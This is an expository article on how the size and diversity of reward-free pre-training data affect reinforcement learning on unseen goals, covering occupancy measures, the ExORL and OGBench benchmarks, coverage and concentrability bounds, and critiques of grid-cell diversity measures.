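# How the size and variety of reward-free pre-training data affect reinforcement learning on unseen goals

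## Pre-training without rewards, then fine-tuning on a goal

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns to act so as to collect as much reward as possible. Traditionally, a designer writes one reward function, and the agent trains on it with no prior knowledge. Developers of language and vision models instead train one large network on broad data, then adapt it to each task. In *Intention-Conditioned Flow Occupancy Models*, Zheng, Park and colleagues (2025) describe the appeal of doing the same in RL, along with two obstacles. Actions have consequences long after the agent takes them, and large collections of recorded behaviour usually come from many people who were trying to do different things. Whether a larger or more varied collection makes a new goal easier to reach is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because "new goal" and "reach" each have several meanings in this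 literature.

### A robot arm and two cubes

For example, a person might spend ten hours controlling a robot arm, using it to push, lift and drop a red cube and a blue cube on a table. No one records a reward for any of these actions. Afterwards, someone sets the goal of putting the red cube on top of the blue one.

The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here the joint angles, gripper opening and cube positions. An *action* $a$ is a small command, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The environment's *dynamics* determine which state comes next, and a *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Ten hours of play, recorded twenty times a second, yield 720,000 transitions from one state to the next. A *reward* function $r$ assigns a number to each state, in this example 1 when the red cube rests on the blue one and 0 otherwise.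 A different reward function would give the same arm at the same table a different task.

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive late. The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, r(s_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

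Suppose the gripper is holding the red cube just above the blue one, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the episode ends at the first success. Lowering the cube completes the stack in 10 steps, so that action is worth $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$. Opening the gripper too early sends the cube across the table and delays success to step 60, so it is worth about 0.55. An agent that picks the action with the higher Q-value lowers the cube.

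None of the ten hours carries a reward, so nobody can compute these numbers in advance. Part of the calculation, though, needs no reward at all. The *occupancy measure* $p^\pi_\gamma(s_f \mid s,a)$ is the distribution of future states that a policy will visit from a given state and action, with a state $t$ steps ahead weighted by $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$. As Zheng and colleagues recall from earlier work, the Q-value is then an average reward over those future states:

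$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_{s_f \sim p^\pi_\gamma(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[r(s_f)\big].$$

Dynamics and behaviour enter only through the occupancy measure $p^\pi_\gamma$, and the task enters only through the reward $r$. This separation is the main reason to expect reward-free data to help, because hours of play can help estimate the occupancy measure and a modest number of labels can help estimate the reward. However, the occupancy measure depends on the policy $\pi$, and the person playing with the cubes did not follow the policy that stacks them best. Pre-training methods differ largely in how they get from one policy's occupancy measure to the other's.

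### What each dataset contains

In the formal setting of Zheng and colleagues, the pre-training dataset holds tuples $(s, a, s', a')$ of a state, an action, the next state and the next action. The policy that collected them may be a mixture of many users' policies. Each user's *intention*, meaning what they were trying to do, is a hidden variable. The fine-tuning dataset holds tuples $(s, a, r)$ that some other policy collected on the task of interest, where $r$ is the reward.

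Written this way, the labelled tuples have no next state. They show which states give reward, but the agent has to learn which states lead to which from the unlabelled set. For the arm, the labelled set might be a few dozen stacking attempts, with every moment labelled 0 or 1. If every attempt failed, every label is 0 and the set gives no clue to where the reward is, however many hours of play the unlabelled set contains. "More data" can therefore mean more hours of play, more varied play or more labels, and studies that increase one often increase another.

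### Three tests of a pre-trained agent

The most demanding test is *zero-shot* use, in which the policy gets no further training. A policy that accepts a target state simply receives the coordinates of the stacked cubes. Many other methods train a policy that accepts a task vector $z$, and someone must first translate the reward function into that vector, commonly by least squares on labelled states:

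$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\big)^2,$$

where $\phi(s)$ is a learned list of features of the state. So labels enter even here. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects to the name on this ground, since zero-shot generalisation ordinarily means doing well on the first attempt with no prior data from the task. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, counts practice episodes instead: the agent must cope within its first episode of deployment, which rules out methods that need several episodes to adjust. In most of the work on task vectors, the "zero" refers to updates of the policy and not to labels.

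The translation step can also fail by itself. Least squares minimizes the average error over all the states, and *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fit can be poor where rewards are high. A stacking reward is 0 almost everywhere, so a vector could fit it well on average and still retrieve a bad policy. A low zero-shot score can therefore come from either weak pre-training or a badly chosen vector.

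*Offline fine-tuning* further updates the policy or its value estimates using a fixed, reward-labelled dataset. The arm does not move until the evaluation, so the agent cannot test actions it is unsure about. This makes errors about actions missing from the dataset hard to correct.

*Online fine-tuning* lifts that restriction too. The robot starts from the pre-trained policy and practises the task, gathering experience with rewards. *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022) contrasts its own protocol with that of URLB, a 2021 benchmark for unsupervised RL that uses online fine-tuning. Exploration now matters, because an agent that never finds the reward has nothing to learn from. It is also harder to tell how much the original data helped, because a good final score may owe as much to the new practice. *Exploration and Online Transfer with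 Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, 2026) considers an intermediate case, in which an agent has to find rewards by interacting but then selects among policies it already has.

Suppose the ten hours of play contain no stacking, and the arm stacks cubes after fine-tuning on labelled attempts. The goal was new to the pre-training stage, but fine-tuning adjusted the policy to that goal's rewards before the evaluation, so the success is not zero-shot in the strict sense. The experiment measures how much pre-training helps later learning, which is still useful to know.

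### What can be new about a goal

A *goal state* is unseen when nothing like it occurs in the pre-training data. In the ten hours of data, for example, neither cube ever rested on the other, so a stack of the two is an unseen goal state. States with continuous coordinates almost never recur exactly, so the experimenter has to choose how different a state must be from those in the data to count as unseen.

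A *start-goal pairing* can be unseen even when the data includes both the start and the goal. For example, the recordings might show the red cube being placed on the blue one, but only in sessions that began with the red cube in the gripper, while the new task starts with it in a drawer. Other recordings show the arm taking cubes out of the drawer. No single trajectory runs from start to goal, so the agent has to join pieces of several, which is called *stitching*. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "goal stitching" from ordinary stitching, which only matters if the recorded behaviour is suboptimal. Goal stitching is useful even with flawless demonstrations, because the agent still has to combine two recordings that each move one object into a single episode that moves both.

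An *environment* is unseen when the world has changed, for example with heavier cubes, a slippery table, or walls in different places. Jeen uses a smart thermostat to illustrate the difference between a new task and a new environment. An agent that trained to hold a home at 22°C and must now hold it at 18°C faces a new task in the same environment. If the agent is moved to an office building and must still hold 22°C, the task is the same but the dynamics are new. The old data may then be inaccurate for the new building as well as incomplete, and collecting more data from the old building may not fix this.

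### What the first stage can produce

The most direct product is a *goal-conditioned policy* $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, which chooses an action based on the current state $s$ and a target state $g$. Training uses hindsight, treating any state reached later in a recording as the goal of the earlier actions, so reward-free trajectories become examples of reaching goals. A target state works well for specifying tasks like "put the red cube there", but it can't naturally express "run as fast as possible".

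*Forward-backward (FB) representations* handle both kinds of task. Two networks, $F(s,a,z)$ and $B(s')$, are trained together so that their dot product approximates how readily the policy with index $z$ will reach $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) describes how to compute $z$ for a given reward as an average over the states in the data, $z = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}[r(s)B(s)]$. The policy for that reward then picks the action that maximises $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

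Seohong Park, Tobias Kreiman and Sergey Levine introduced *Hilbert representations* (HILP) in 2024. The method trains a network to map states into a space where the straight-line distance between two states approximates the smallest number of steps from one to the other. A policy then learns to move in any given direction in that space. A goal can be specified as a direction, and regression can convert a more general reward function into one.

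A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and action. At test time, a planner uses the model to simulate sequences of actions and scores the predicted states with the reward function. Small errors compound over long sequences. According to *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022), FB and related methods avoid this planning step by summarising the long-term relations between states beforehand.

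An *occupancy model* generates distant future states without generating all the steps in between. Fine-tuning then uses the labelled data to train a *reward predictor*, which predicts the reward of any state, and averages its predictions over the generated states to estimate a Q-value. InFOM, the method of Zheng and colleagues, takes this approach and conditions the occupancy model on an inferred intention.

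### ExORL

Much of the evidence on unseen tasks comes from two collections of simulated data. Yarats and colleagues built ExORL to test how well offline RL works when the data do not come from the task being tested. Their experiments cover twelve tasks in five environments from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated bodies. A two-legged Walker must stand, walk, run or flip. A Cheetah runs forward or backward, a point mass in a maze moves to one of four corners, a Jaco arm reaches for a target, and a cart swings up a pole. Later users have changed the list. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen, in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (2023), include four reaching tasks for the arm and five tasks for a Quadruped, which is not in the original table.

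The procedure has three steps: collect, relabel and learn. First, an exploration algorithm, the *collector*, moves the body without a task reward and stores transitions $(s, a, s')$, by default one million over 1,000 episodes. Of the nine collectors, one acts uniformly at random. ICM, Disagreement and RND seek out situations that a predictive model gets wrong, APT and ProtoRL maximise an estimate of how much of the state space they have covered, and DIAYN, SMM and APS aim to learn a diverse set of skills. Next, the experimenter evaluates a task's reward function at every stored transition, which produces one labelled copy of the dataset per task. An offline RL algorithm then trains a policy on that copy for 500,000 updates, and the policy runs in the simulator only after training, to be scored.

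In this original form, ExORL does not pre-train a network. The first phase produces a dataset, and each task's policy is trained from scratch. Relabelling gives every transition a reward, so the design is good for comparing collectors at a fixed number of transitions but cannot by itself show how few labels would be enough. Later researchers have used the same reward-free transitions to pre-train models such as FB, with a small set of labelled states to identify the task. Scores reported "on ExORL" in two papers may therefore come from quite different tests.

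### OGBench

Park and colleagues designed OGBench for goal-reaching from fixed, reward-free data. It has 8 types of environment and 85 datasets.

| Environment | What the agent has to do | Dataset families | Transitions per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | Steer a point through a maze | navigate, stitch | 1 million |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze | navigate, stitch, explore | 1 million (explore: 5 million) |
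| HumanoidMaze | Walk a humanoid through a maze | navigate, stitch | 2 or 4 million |
| AntSoccer | Dribble a ball to a location | navigate, stitch | 1 or 4 million |
| Cube | Arrange one to four blocks with a robot arm | play, noisy | 1 to 5 million |
| Scene | Handle a block, drawer, window and button locks | play, noisy | 1 million |
| Puzzle | Press buttons that also toggle their neighbours | play, noisy | 1 to 5 million |
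| Powderworld | Draw a target picture with brushes such as sand or fire | play | 1 to 5 million |

The families are named for how their data were collected. In the mazes, *navigate* data come from a noisy expert that travels to one random destination after another. *Stitch* data consist of short trips of at most four maze cells, so an agent may have to join up to eight of them to complete a test route. AntSoccer's stitch data instead put walking the maze without the ball and dribbling it in separate trajectories. *Explore* data come from a walker that receives a new random direction every ten steps, with heavy noise on its actions, so the behaviour is low-quality but covers a lot of ground. For the arm, *play* data come from scripts that handle objects at random, with noise that persists from one moment to the next. *Noisy* data come from scripts that react to the current state, with larger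 and independent noise, and cover more of the state space. Powderworld's play data are random scribbles.

These sizes affect which comparisons can separate quantity from variety. Within a given maze, the navigate and stitch datasets have the same number of transitions, as do the play and noisy datasets for each arm task, so a comparison within either pair holds size fixed. AntMaze's explore dataset is five times as large as its navigate dataset, so comparing those two changes both size and collection method. Size also rises with difficulty. The four-block Cube task comes with five million transitions and the one-block task with one million, so a plot of success against dataset size across OGBench would mostly reflect task difficulty.

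Each task has five fixed start-goal pairs for evaluation, with slight random variation in both start and goal, and the score is the average success rate over them. The agent receives a complete state as its goal, but in the arm tasks only the objects have to match, not the arm's pose. The scripts that generated the Cube play data already stack blocks, so stacking two cubes is not an unseen behaviour on OGBench, although a particular arrangement of four may be. The largest Puzzle has 24 buttons, which gives $2^{24}$ (16,777,216) configurations. Its datasets hold five million transitions, so they would miss about 70 per cent of the configurations even if none repeated. The stitch datasets test unseen pairings. OGBench does not test unseen environments. Park and colleagues state that dynamics stay the same between training and evaluation, and that they do not test visual generalisation to entirely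 new objects.

OGBench also has a version with rewards, which makes it usable for the fine-tuning stage. For every locomotion and arm dataset, OGBench fixes one of the five goals and relabels the data, which gives 410 single-goal tasks. The reward is minus the number of unfinished subtasks, so an arm with two cubes out of place receives −2, then −1 once it has placed one of them. This reward is more informative than the 0 or 1 in the stacking example because it reflects partial progress. In the mazes, which have no subtasks, the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal.

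## What theory says about coverage and labels

When an agent explores an environment before its task is chosen, the amount of exploration it needs depends on how many tasks it must be ready for. In the hardest case, it must be ready for every possible task. Jin, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) analysed this case in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* for environments with a finite number of states and actions.

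### Exploring without a reward

The environment has $S$ states and $A$ actions, and each episode lasts $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. In the exploration phase, the agent runs episodes and records what happens. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function, which may be chosen to be difficult. The agent must then use only the recordings to compute a policy whose expected total reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

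Some states are so hard to reach that no dataset could cover them well. Jin and colleagues call a state $\delta$-significant at a given step if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least $\delta$. The agent can ignore the other states, because a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes adds almost nothing to any policy's expected reward.

Their algorithm goes through every state and step in turn. It invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 otherwise, then uses an existing RL algorithm to learn policies that get there. On arrival the agent acts at random, so that the data include every action. Finally, the agent repeatedly picks one of all these policies at random, runs it and stores the trajectory. If $\mu_h(s,a)$ is the probability that the resulting data contain action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, then for every significant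 state and every action,

$$\max_\pi \frac{P^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH.$$

No policy, in other words, visits any significant state-action pair more than $2SAH$ times as often as the data do. The agent can then estimate the dynamics by counting transitions and plan for whatever reward arrives. With high probability, the number of exploration episodes it needs is at most

$$c\left[\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{S^4AH^7\iota^3}{\epsilon}\right],$$

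where $c$ is a constant and $\iota$ is a logarithmic factor. When $\epsilon$ is small, the part with $\epsilon^2$ dominates. Halving the permitted error then quadruples the number of episodes, as does doubling the number of states, while doubling the number of actions only doubles it. The same dataset works for any number of reward functions.

An agent needs to explore more when it doesn't know the reward. If it knows the reward in advance, on the order of $SAH^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes are enough. Jin and colleagues prove that every reward-free method needs at least on the order of $S^2AH^2/\epsilon^2$, which is 100 times as many in an environment with 100 states. With one known reward, the agent only has to estimate how good the consequences of an action are on average. To be ready for any reward, it has to estimate the probability of each possible next state, and there may be $S$ of them.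 The proof relies on the number of reward functions being unlimited. Jin and colleagues leave open whether fewer episodes would be enough for a short list of tasks, fixed in advance but hidden from the agent. They also leave a gap between $H^5$ in the upper bound and $H^2$ in the lower one. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses that gap, which concerns whether long episodes make the problem fundamentally harder.

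The extra factor of $S$ disappears in *linear* environments, where the transition probabilities and rewards are linear functions of $d$ known features of the state and action. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that about $d^2H^5/\epsilon^2$ samples are enough for any number of rewards in this setting, and that even an agent that knows its reward needs at least the order of $d^2H^2/\epsilon^2$. Both bounds grow as $d^2$ and do not depend on the number of states.

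The planning guarantee requires a data distribution whose coverage satisfies the $2SAH$ ratio, and enough samples from that distribution. A dataset of someone playing with two cubes for ten hours is not collected to satisfy this ratio, so its episode count alone gives no guarantee.

### Concentrability

Theorists call this kind of ratio a *concentrability coefficient*. Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, review several versions. A simple one, for a single policy, is

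$$C^\pi = \sup_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends on each state-action pair and $\mu$ is that pair's share of the data. By convention, 0/0 counts as 0, and the coefficient is infinite if the policy visits a pair that the data lack.

In this simplified example, the robot arm's world has only four states, and we ignore actions. The table compares two sets of recordings with a policy that stacks the red cube.

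| Red cube is | Policy's share | Dataset A | Ratio | Dataset B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the drawer | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.67 |
| in the gripper | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| on the table | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| on the blue cube | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 | infinite |

The coefficient is the largest ratio in the column, so it is 4 for dataset A and infinite for dataset B. Recording ten times as many hours of the same play would not change the shares in dataset B, so the coefficient would still be infinite. Adding a few minutes of stacking would make it finite. If stacks made up 1 per cent of the data, the coefficient would be about 40. Missing states do not matter if the policy never visits them, so the data need not include a cube on the floor.

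*Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes *full coverage*, where the ratio stays below a finite limit for all policies, from *partial coverage*, where it is finite for the optimal policy. Partial coverage can be enough when the task is known. For an unseen goal, nobody knows during pre-training which policy will be optimal, so a guarantee for every goal needs something close to full coverage. Santos and colleagues give a related argument for varied data. If an adversary could choose any distribution of states and actions for the agent to face, a uniform data distribution would minimise the worst mismatch.

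If the coefficient is infinite, the guarantee is empty, though an agent may still succeed. A finite coefficient does not ensure success. Santos and colleagues trained two Q-learning methods on reward-labelled data from six small environments, and designed some of the datasets to include every state-action pair at least once. This helped ordinary Q-learning considerably, but both methods still did worse as the data moved further from the behaviour of an optimal policy. They conclude that a bounded coefficient may not be enough. This is a weak test of the theory, though, because the coefficient can be finite but enormous when a pair appears only once in a large dataset.

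### Splitting the error in Q

Coverage bounds like these treat the dataset as a single source of information, but a pre-trained agent has two sources, the reward-free data and the labels. The formula for Q as an average reward over future states lets us separate their effects.

For a fixed policy, state and action, let $p$ be the true occupancy measure and $\hat p$ the learned one. Let $r$ be the true reward, between 0 and 1, and $\hat r$ the reward predictor. Then $Q = \mathbb{E}_{p}[r]/(1-\gamma)$, as before, and the agent estimates it as $\hat Q = \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[\hat r]/(1-\gamma)$.

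Adding and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[r]$ gives

$$|\hat Q - Q| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[|\hat r - r|\big] + \big|\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[r]\big|\Big).$$

The expression $\mathbb{E}_{\hat p}[|\hat r - r|]$ is the reward predictor's average error on the states that the occupancy model generates. An experimenter can more easily measure its error on labelled states. If $\hat p$ gives no state more than $C$ times the probability that it has in the labelled data, the error on generated states is at most $C$ times the error on labelled ones. The other difference compares the average of the same reward under two distributions. Because the reward lies between 0 and 1, this is at most their *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $\hat p$ assign to any set of states. Therefore

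$$|\hat Q - Q| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{C \cdot \mathbb{E}_{\text{labels}}\big[|\hat r - r|\big]}_{\text{reward error}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{TV}(\hat p, p)}_{\text{occupancy error}}\Big).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, $C = 3$, an average error of 0.02 on the labelled data and a total variation distance of 0.05, the bound is $100 \times (3 \times 0.02 + 0.05) = 11$, on a scale where Q runs from 0 to 100. Unlimited reward-free data could remove only the 5 points of occupancy error, and perfect labels would remove only the 6 points of reward error.

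Whether a bound of 11 is small enough depends on how much the actions differ in value. Suppose the arm now earns 1 at every step while the stack stands, so that lowering the cube is worth about 90 and dropping it about 55. If the bound holds for both actions, the agent will still rank lowering above dropping, because its estimate is at least 79 for lowering and at most 66 for dropping. But a slower way of lowering the cube that takes 20 steps is worth about 82, and the agent could easily confuse it with the best action.

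$C$ depends heavily on whether the labels include successes. Under the best action, about 90 per cent of the occupancy measure falls on finished stacks. If finished stacks make up 30 per cent of the labelled states, the ratio there is 3, as in the example. If they make up only 2 per cent, the ratio is 45, and the same average reward error of 0.02 gives a bound of 95, which is almost no guarantee. This failure is realistic. A predictor that outputs 0 for every state would be wrong only on that 2 per cent, so its average error would be 0.02, but the agent would value every action at 0.

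Reward-free data mainly affect the occupancy error, and labels mainly affect the reward error. The separation is imperfect because the learned occupancy measure also affects $C$, and features learned in pre-training may help the reward predictor. An experimenter also cannot use the split to decide whether to collect more hours of data or more varied data, because both can reduce the same distance.

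The derivation is simple and covers only a fixed policy, but fine-tuning changes the policy. InFOM's fine-tuning, for example, favours actions that score well under some inferred intention. Zheng and colleagues also estimate each average from 16 generated future states, which adds sampling noise that the bound does not account for.

### A published version of the split

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar two-part result that includes policy learning. They assume a linear environment with $d$ known features, $N_0$ labelled samples and $N_1$ unlabelled ones. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards of at most 1, the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most about

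$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0^\dagger + N_1C_1^\dagger}} \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0^\dagger}}.$$

Here $C_0^\dagger$ and $C_1^\dagger$ measure how well each dataset covers the features that the optimal policy encounters. Larger values are better, unlike with a concentrability coefficient. The expression on the left reflects uncertainty about dynamics and shrinks with either kind of data, while the one on the right reflects uncertainty about rewards and shrinks only with labelled data. Adding 99,000 unlabelled samples to 1,000 labelled ones with the same coverage cuts the dynamics error to a tenth but does not change the reward error.

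In this bound, size and diversity are multiplied together, so doubling the number of unlabelled samples has the same effect as doubling their coverage coefficient. If the coefficient is zero, extra samples contribute nothing. The coefficient depends on the task, so one dataset can have good coverage for running and poor coverage for jumping. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the approach from linear functions to the more flexible class of kernel functions.

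To get this guarantee, Hu and colleagues lower each predicted reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty. Otherwise the agent may head for an unlabelled state because its predicted reward is too high. Zhu and colleagues also use a cautious reward estimate, and show that the labelled data then need only cover the optimal policy, while the labelled and unlabelled data together must cover all policies. The labels can be this narrow because underestimating the reward does no harm in states the optimal policy never visits. For the arm, the labels would have to include successful stacking, and the unlabelled play would have to include everything else the arm might do.

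The motivating case is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which a device records neural signals every second but a measure of the patient's slowness arrives only every 120 seconds. The experiment illustrating the theory uses a three-by-three grid, with 120 labelled samples and a varying amount of unlabelled data from random exploration. A version of the method given the true dynamics did slightly better at first, but its advantage shrank quickly as the unlabelled set grew. This comparison varies the amount of unlabelled data while holding the collection method fixed, but random exploration easily covers nine squares, so the result is little evidence about larger environments.

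### Diversity relative to a target policy

Concentrability treats every state as unrelated to every other. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *On Sample-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of data diversity that takes into account what the learner can infer from one state about another. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of value functions that the learner considers at step $h$, and let $g$ be the difference between any two of them. The diversity of data with distribution $d^\mu$, relative to a target policy $\pi$, is the smallest number $\mathcal{C}(\pi;\epsilon)$ such that, at every step and for every such $g$,

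$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi_h}[g]\big)^2 \le \mathcal{C}(\pi;\epsilon)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{d^\mu_h}[g^2] + \epsilon.$$

When this number is small, two value functions that nearly agree on the data must also nearly agree, on average, where the target policy leads. A smaller number means more useful data, despite the name.

This number can be small even when raw coverage is poor. Suppose a state is a single position $x$, the data contain only $x = 1$, and the target policy visits only $x = 2$. The concentrability coefficient is infinite. But if the learner considers only value functions of the form $wx$, then $g(x) = wx$ for some $w$, and the condition becomes $(2w)^2 \le \mathcal{C}\, w^2$. The number is 4, because the learner's estimate at position 1 determines its estimate at position 2. If the learner stored a separate value for each position, data from position 1 would not constrain its estimate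 at position 2. The allowance $\epsilon$ covers cases where the policy visits a missing state so rarely that even a large error there barely changes the average.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that their measure with $\epsilon = 0$ never exceeds the single-policy concentrability coefficient and is often much smaller. For three families of offline algorithms, including a new one based on posterior sampling, they bound the learned policy's shortfall by a quantity proportional to $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}(\pi;1/\sqrt{K})/K}$, where $K$ is the number of episodes. The target $\pi$ can be any policy, so if the data do not support the optimal one, the guarantee still applies to the best policy they do support. The result assumes that the data include rewards and that the chosen class of functions can represent the relevant values. For pre-training, it suggests that a count of visited states cannot fully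 describe diversity, because the same data may be diverse enough for one goal and network but not for another.

### New environments and finite samples

All of these results assume fixed dynamics. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, study the case where dynamics and rewards can both vary. The agent receives reward-labelled trajectories from $n$ training environments drawn at random from a distribution. It must produce one policy that does well on average in new environments from the same distribution, with no further interaction.

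Wang and colleagues first show that the data must record which environment each trajectory came from. Without these labels, the pooled data are indistinguishable from data from a single, averaged environment. In their example with three actions, the outer two always earn 1 in the pooled data and the middle one always earns 0. An agent that relies on those averages earns 0 on average across the real environments, whereas always choosing the middle action would earn 0.5.

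When the agent does have labels for the environments, the bound on its shortfall for one of their two algorithms is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log \mathcal{N}}{n}} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{i,\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_{i,h}(s_h,a_h)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ measures the size of the policy class and $\Gamma_{i,h}$ is the uncertainty in environment $i$ at step $h$, averaged over the states that the best general policy $\pi^*$ visits. Variety of environments and quantity of data have separate effects here. Going from 10 buildings to 40 would halve the first part of the bound for a smart thermostat, while more years of records from the same 10 would reduce only the uncertainty within them. The theorem does not cover an agent that trains without rewards and receives a new goal in a familiar environment.

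*DT-JEPA* (Ni, Ni and colleagues, October 2026) gives a bound for reward-free pre-training. Its method, also called DT-JEPA, trains a transformer to imitate recorded actions, guided by a prediction of what will happen next. The bound compares the policy learned from $N$ trajectory segments with the policy that the same procedure would learn from unlimited data. Apart from an approximation error that more data cannot remove, the gap shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. The theorem assumes a finite set of possible policies, a fixed predictor and a finite limit on how much more often the unlimited-data policy visits any situation than the recordings do.

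This bound has limited implications for unseen goals because the comparison is with the unlimited-data policy, which is the best imitation of the recorded behaviour. If ten hours of play contain no stacking, a perfect imitator does not stack the cubes. Ni and colleagues adapt the policy to new rewards by online fine-tuning, which the theorem does not cover.

### What the theorems leave out

Full coverage is impossible for realistic robots. If 20 numbers describe the state of an arm and its surroundings, and each can fall into 10 ranges, there are $10^{20}$ combinations, while ten hours of play provide only 720,000 transitions. OGBench's largest Puzzle has only $2^{24}$ button configurations, but the bound of Jin and colleagues contains the square of that number, about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, and the dataset has five million transitions.

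The Puzzle also shows why such a figure can be far too pessimistic. Each press affects only a button and its neighbours, so 24 local rules describe all the button dynamics. A network that learned those rules could predict the outcome of a press in configurations it had never seen. Jin and colleagues' analysis treats every configuration as a separate state, so it cannot use these rules. They leave the extension to function approximation as an open problem.

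The linear theories let learning carry over between states, but they assume the right features are given, whereas a pre-trained neural network has to learn its features from the same limited data. Nguyen-Tang and Arora allow more general function classes, provided the class suits the problem, and their bound grows with the size of the class. None of these results predicts which features a network will learn from a given set of recordings, or how the network will behave far from those recordings.

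Generalisation can also make a policy worse. In an artificial environment with four states, Santos and colleagues used a linear model that forced the values of two state-action pairs to rise and fall together. When the pairs appeared about equally often in the data, the agent chose correctly in both states where it had to act. When one pair made up more than about 65 per cent of the data, it chose wrongly in both. Adding more recordings of a familiar situation can therefore harm the policy that such a model produces.

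## How the diversity of a dataset is measured

A concentrability coefficient compares a dataset with the policy for one goal, so researchers cannot compute it until they have chosen the goal. To measure the diversity of a reward-free dataset, they have to work from the recordings alone. Several formulas do this, and they can rank the same two datasets in opposite orders. Some also give higher values almost automatically as recordings accumulate, so researchers who rely on one of these may report an effect of diversity when they have only varied the dataset's size.

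### Occupied grid cells

The simplest method divides the state space into a grid and counts the cells that contain at least one recorded state:

$$X_{\text{bin}} = \frac{\text{number of occupied cells}}{\text{number of cells}}.$$

If the table is divided into a 10 × 10 grid and the red cube visits 37 of the squares, coverage is 0.37. A square the cube crossed once counts as much as one where it stayed for an hour.

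Measured coverage depends on the size of the cells. Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2020), in *How do Offline Measures for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning behave?*, choose the grid so that evenly spread data would put about five points in each cell. With $N$ points in $d$ dimensions, this means $(N/5)^{1/d}$ divisions per dimension. For 5,000 points in 25 dimensions, the formula gives 1.3. Rounding down leaves a single cell, so every dataset has 100 per cent coverage. Rounding up gives two divisions per dimension and 33.5 million cells, of which the data can occupy at most 5,000. *Improving the Exploration of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Domains* (2020) rounds up and then rescales the score, so that a dataset gets the maximum when every point is in a different cell. Hollenstein and colleagues test the measure on artificial 25-dimensional data and conclude that it is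 not useful in high dimensions.

### InFOM's correlation between size and diversity

Zheng and colleagues used a cell count to justify treating dataset size as a stand-in for diversity. They took the ExORL data for two tasks, Cheetah run and Quadruped jump, and divided the continuous state space into a high-dimensional grid with a resolution of "up to $10^{-2}$". They measured diversity by counting the unique cells that each dataset occupied. Larger datasets occupied more cells, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the two tasks. They concluded that they could study the effect of diverse pre-training data by varying its size, and in their next experiment they varied it from 1,000 to 1 million transitions.

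The trouble is that a grid this fine has far more cells than any dataset could fill. Cheetah's state consists of 17 numbers. If each ranges from −1 to 1, cells of width 0.01 give 200 bins per dimension, and the grid has

$$200^{17} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{39}$$

cells. A million transitions can occupy at most about one in $10^{33}$ of them. In a grid like that, two states share a cell only if they are nearly identical, so the count can approach a count of transitions.

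Noise alone can produce a high count of unique cells. Suppose a robot trembles around one posture, so that each of its 17 coordinates falls at random into one of four neighbouring bins. This gives $4^{17}$, or about 17 billion, possible cells. Among a million recorded states, only about 29 pairs would share a cell, so the dataset would score roughly 999,970 unique cells even though the robot stayed near one posture. A million completely different postures would score only slightly higher.

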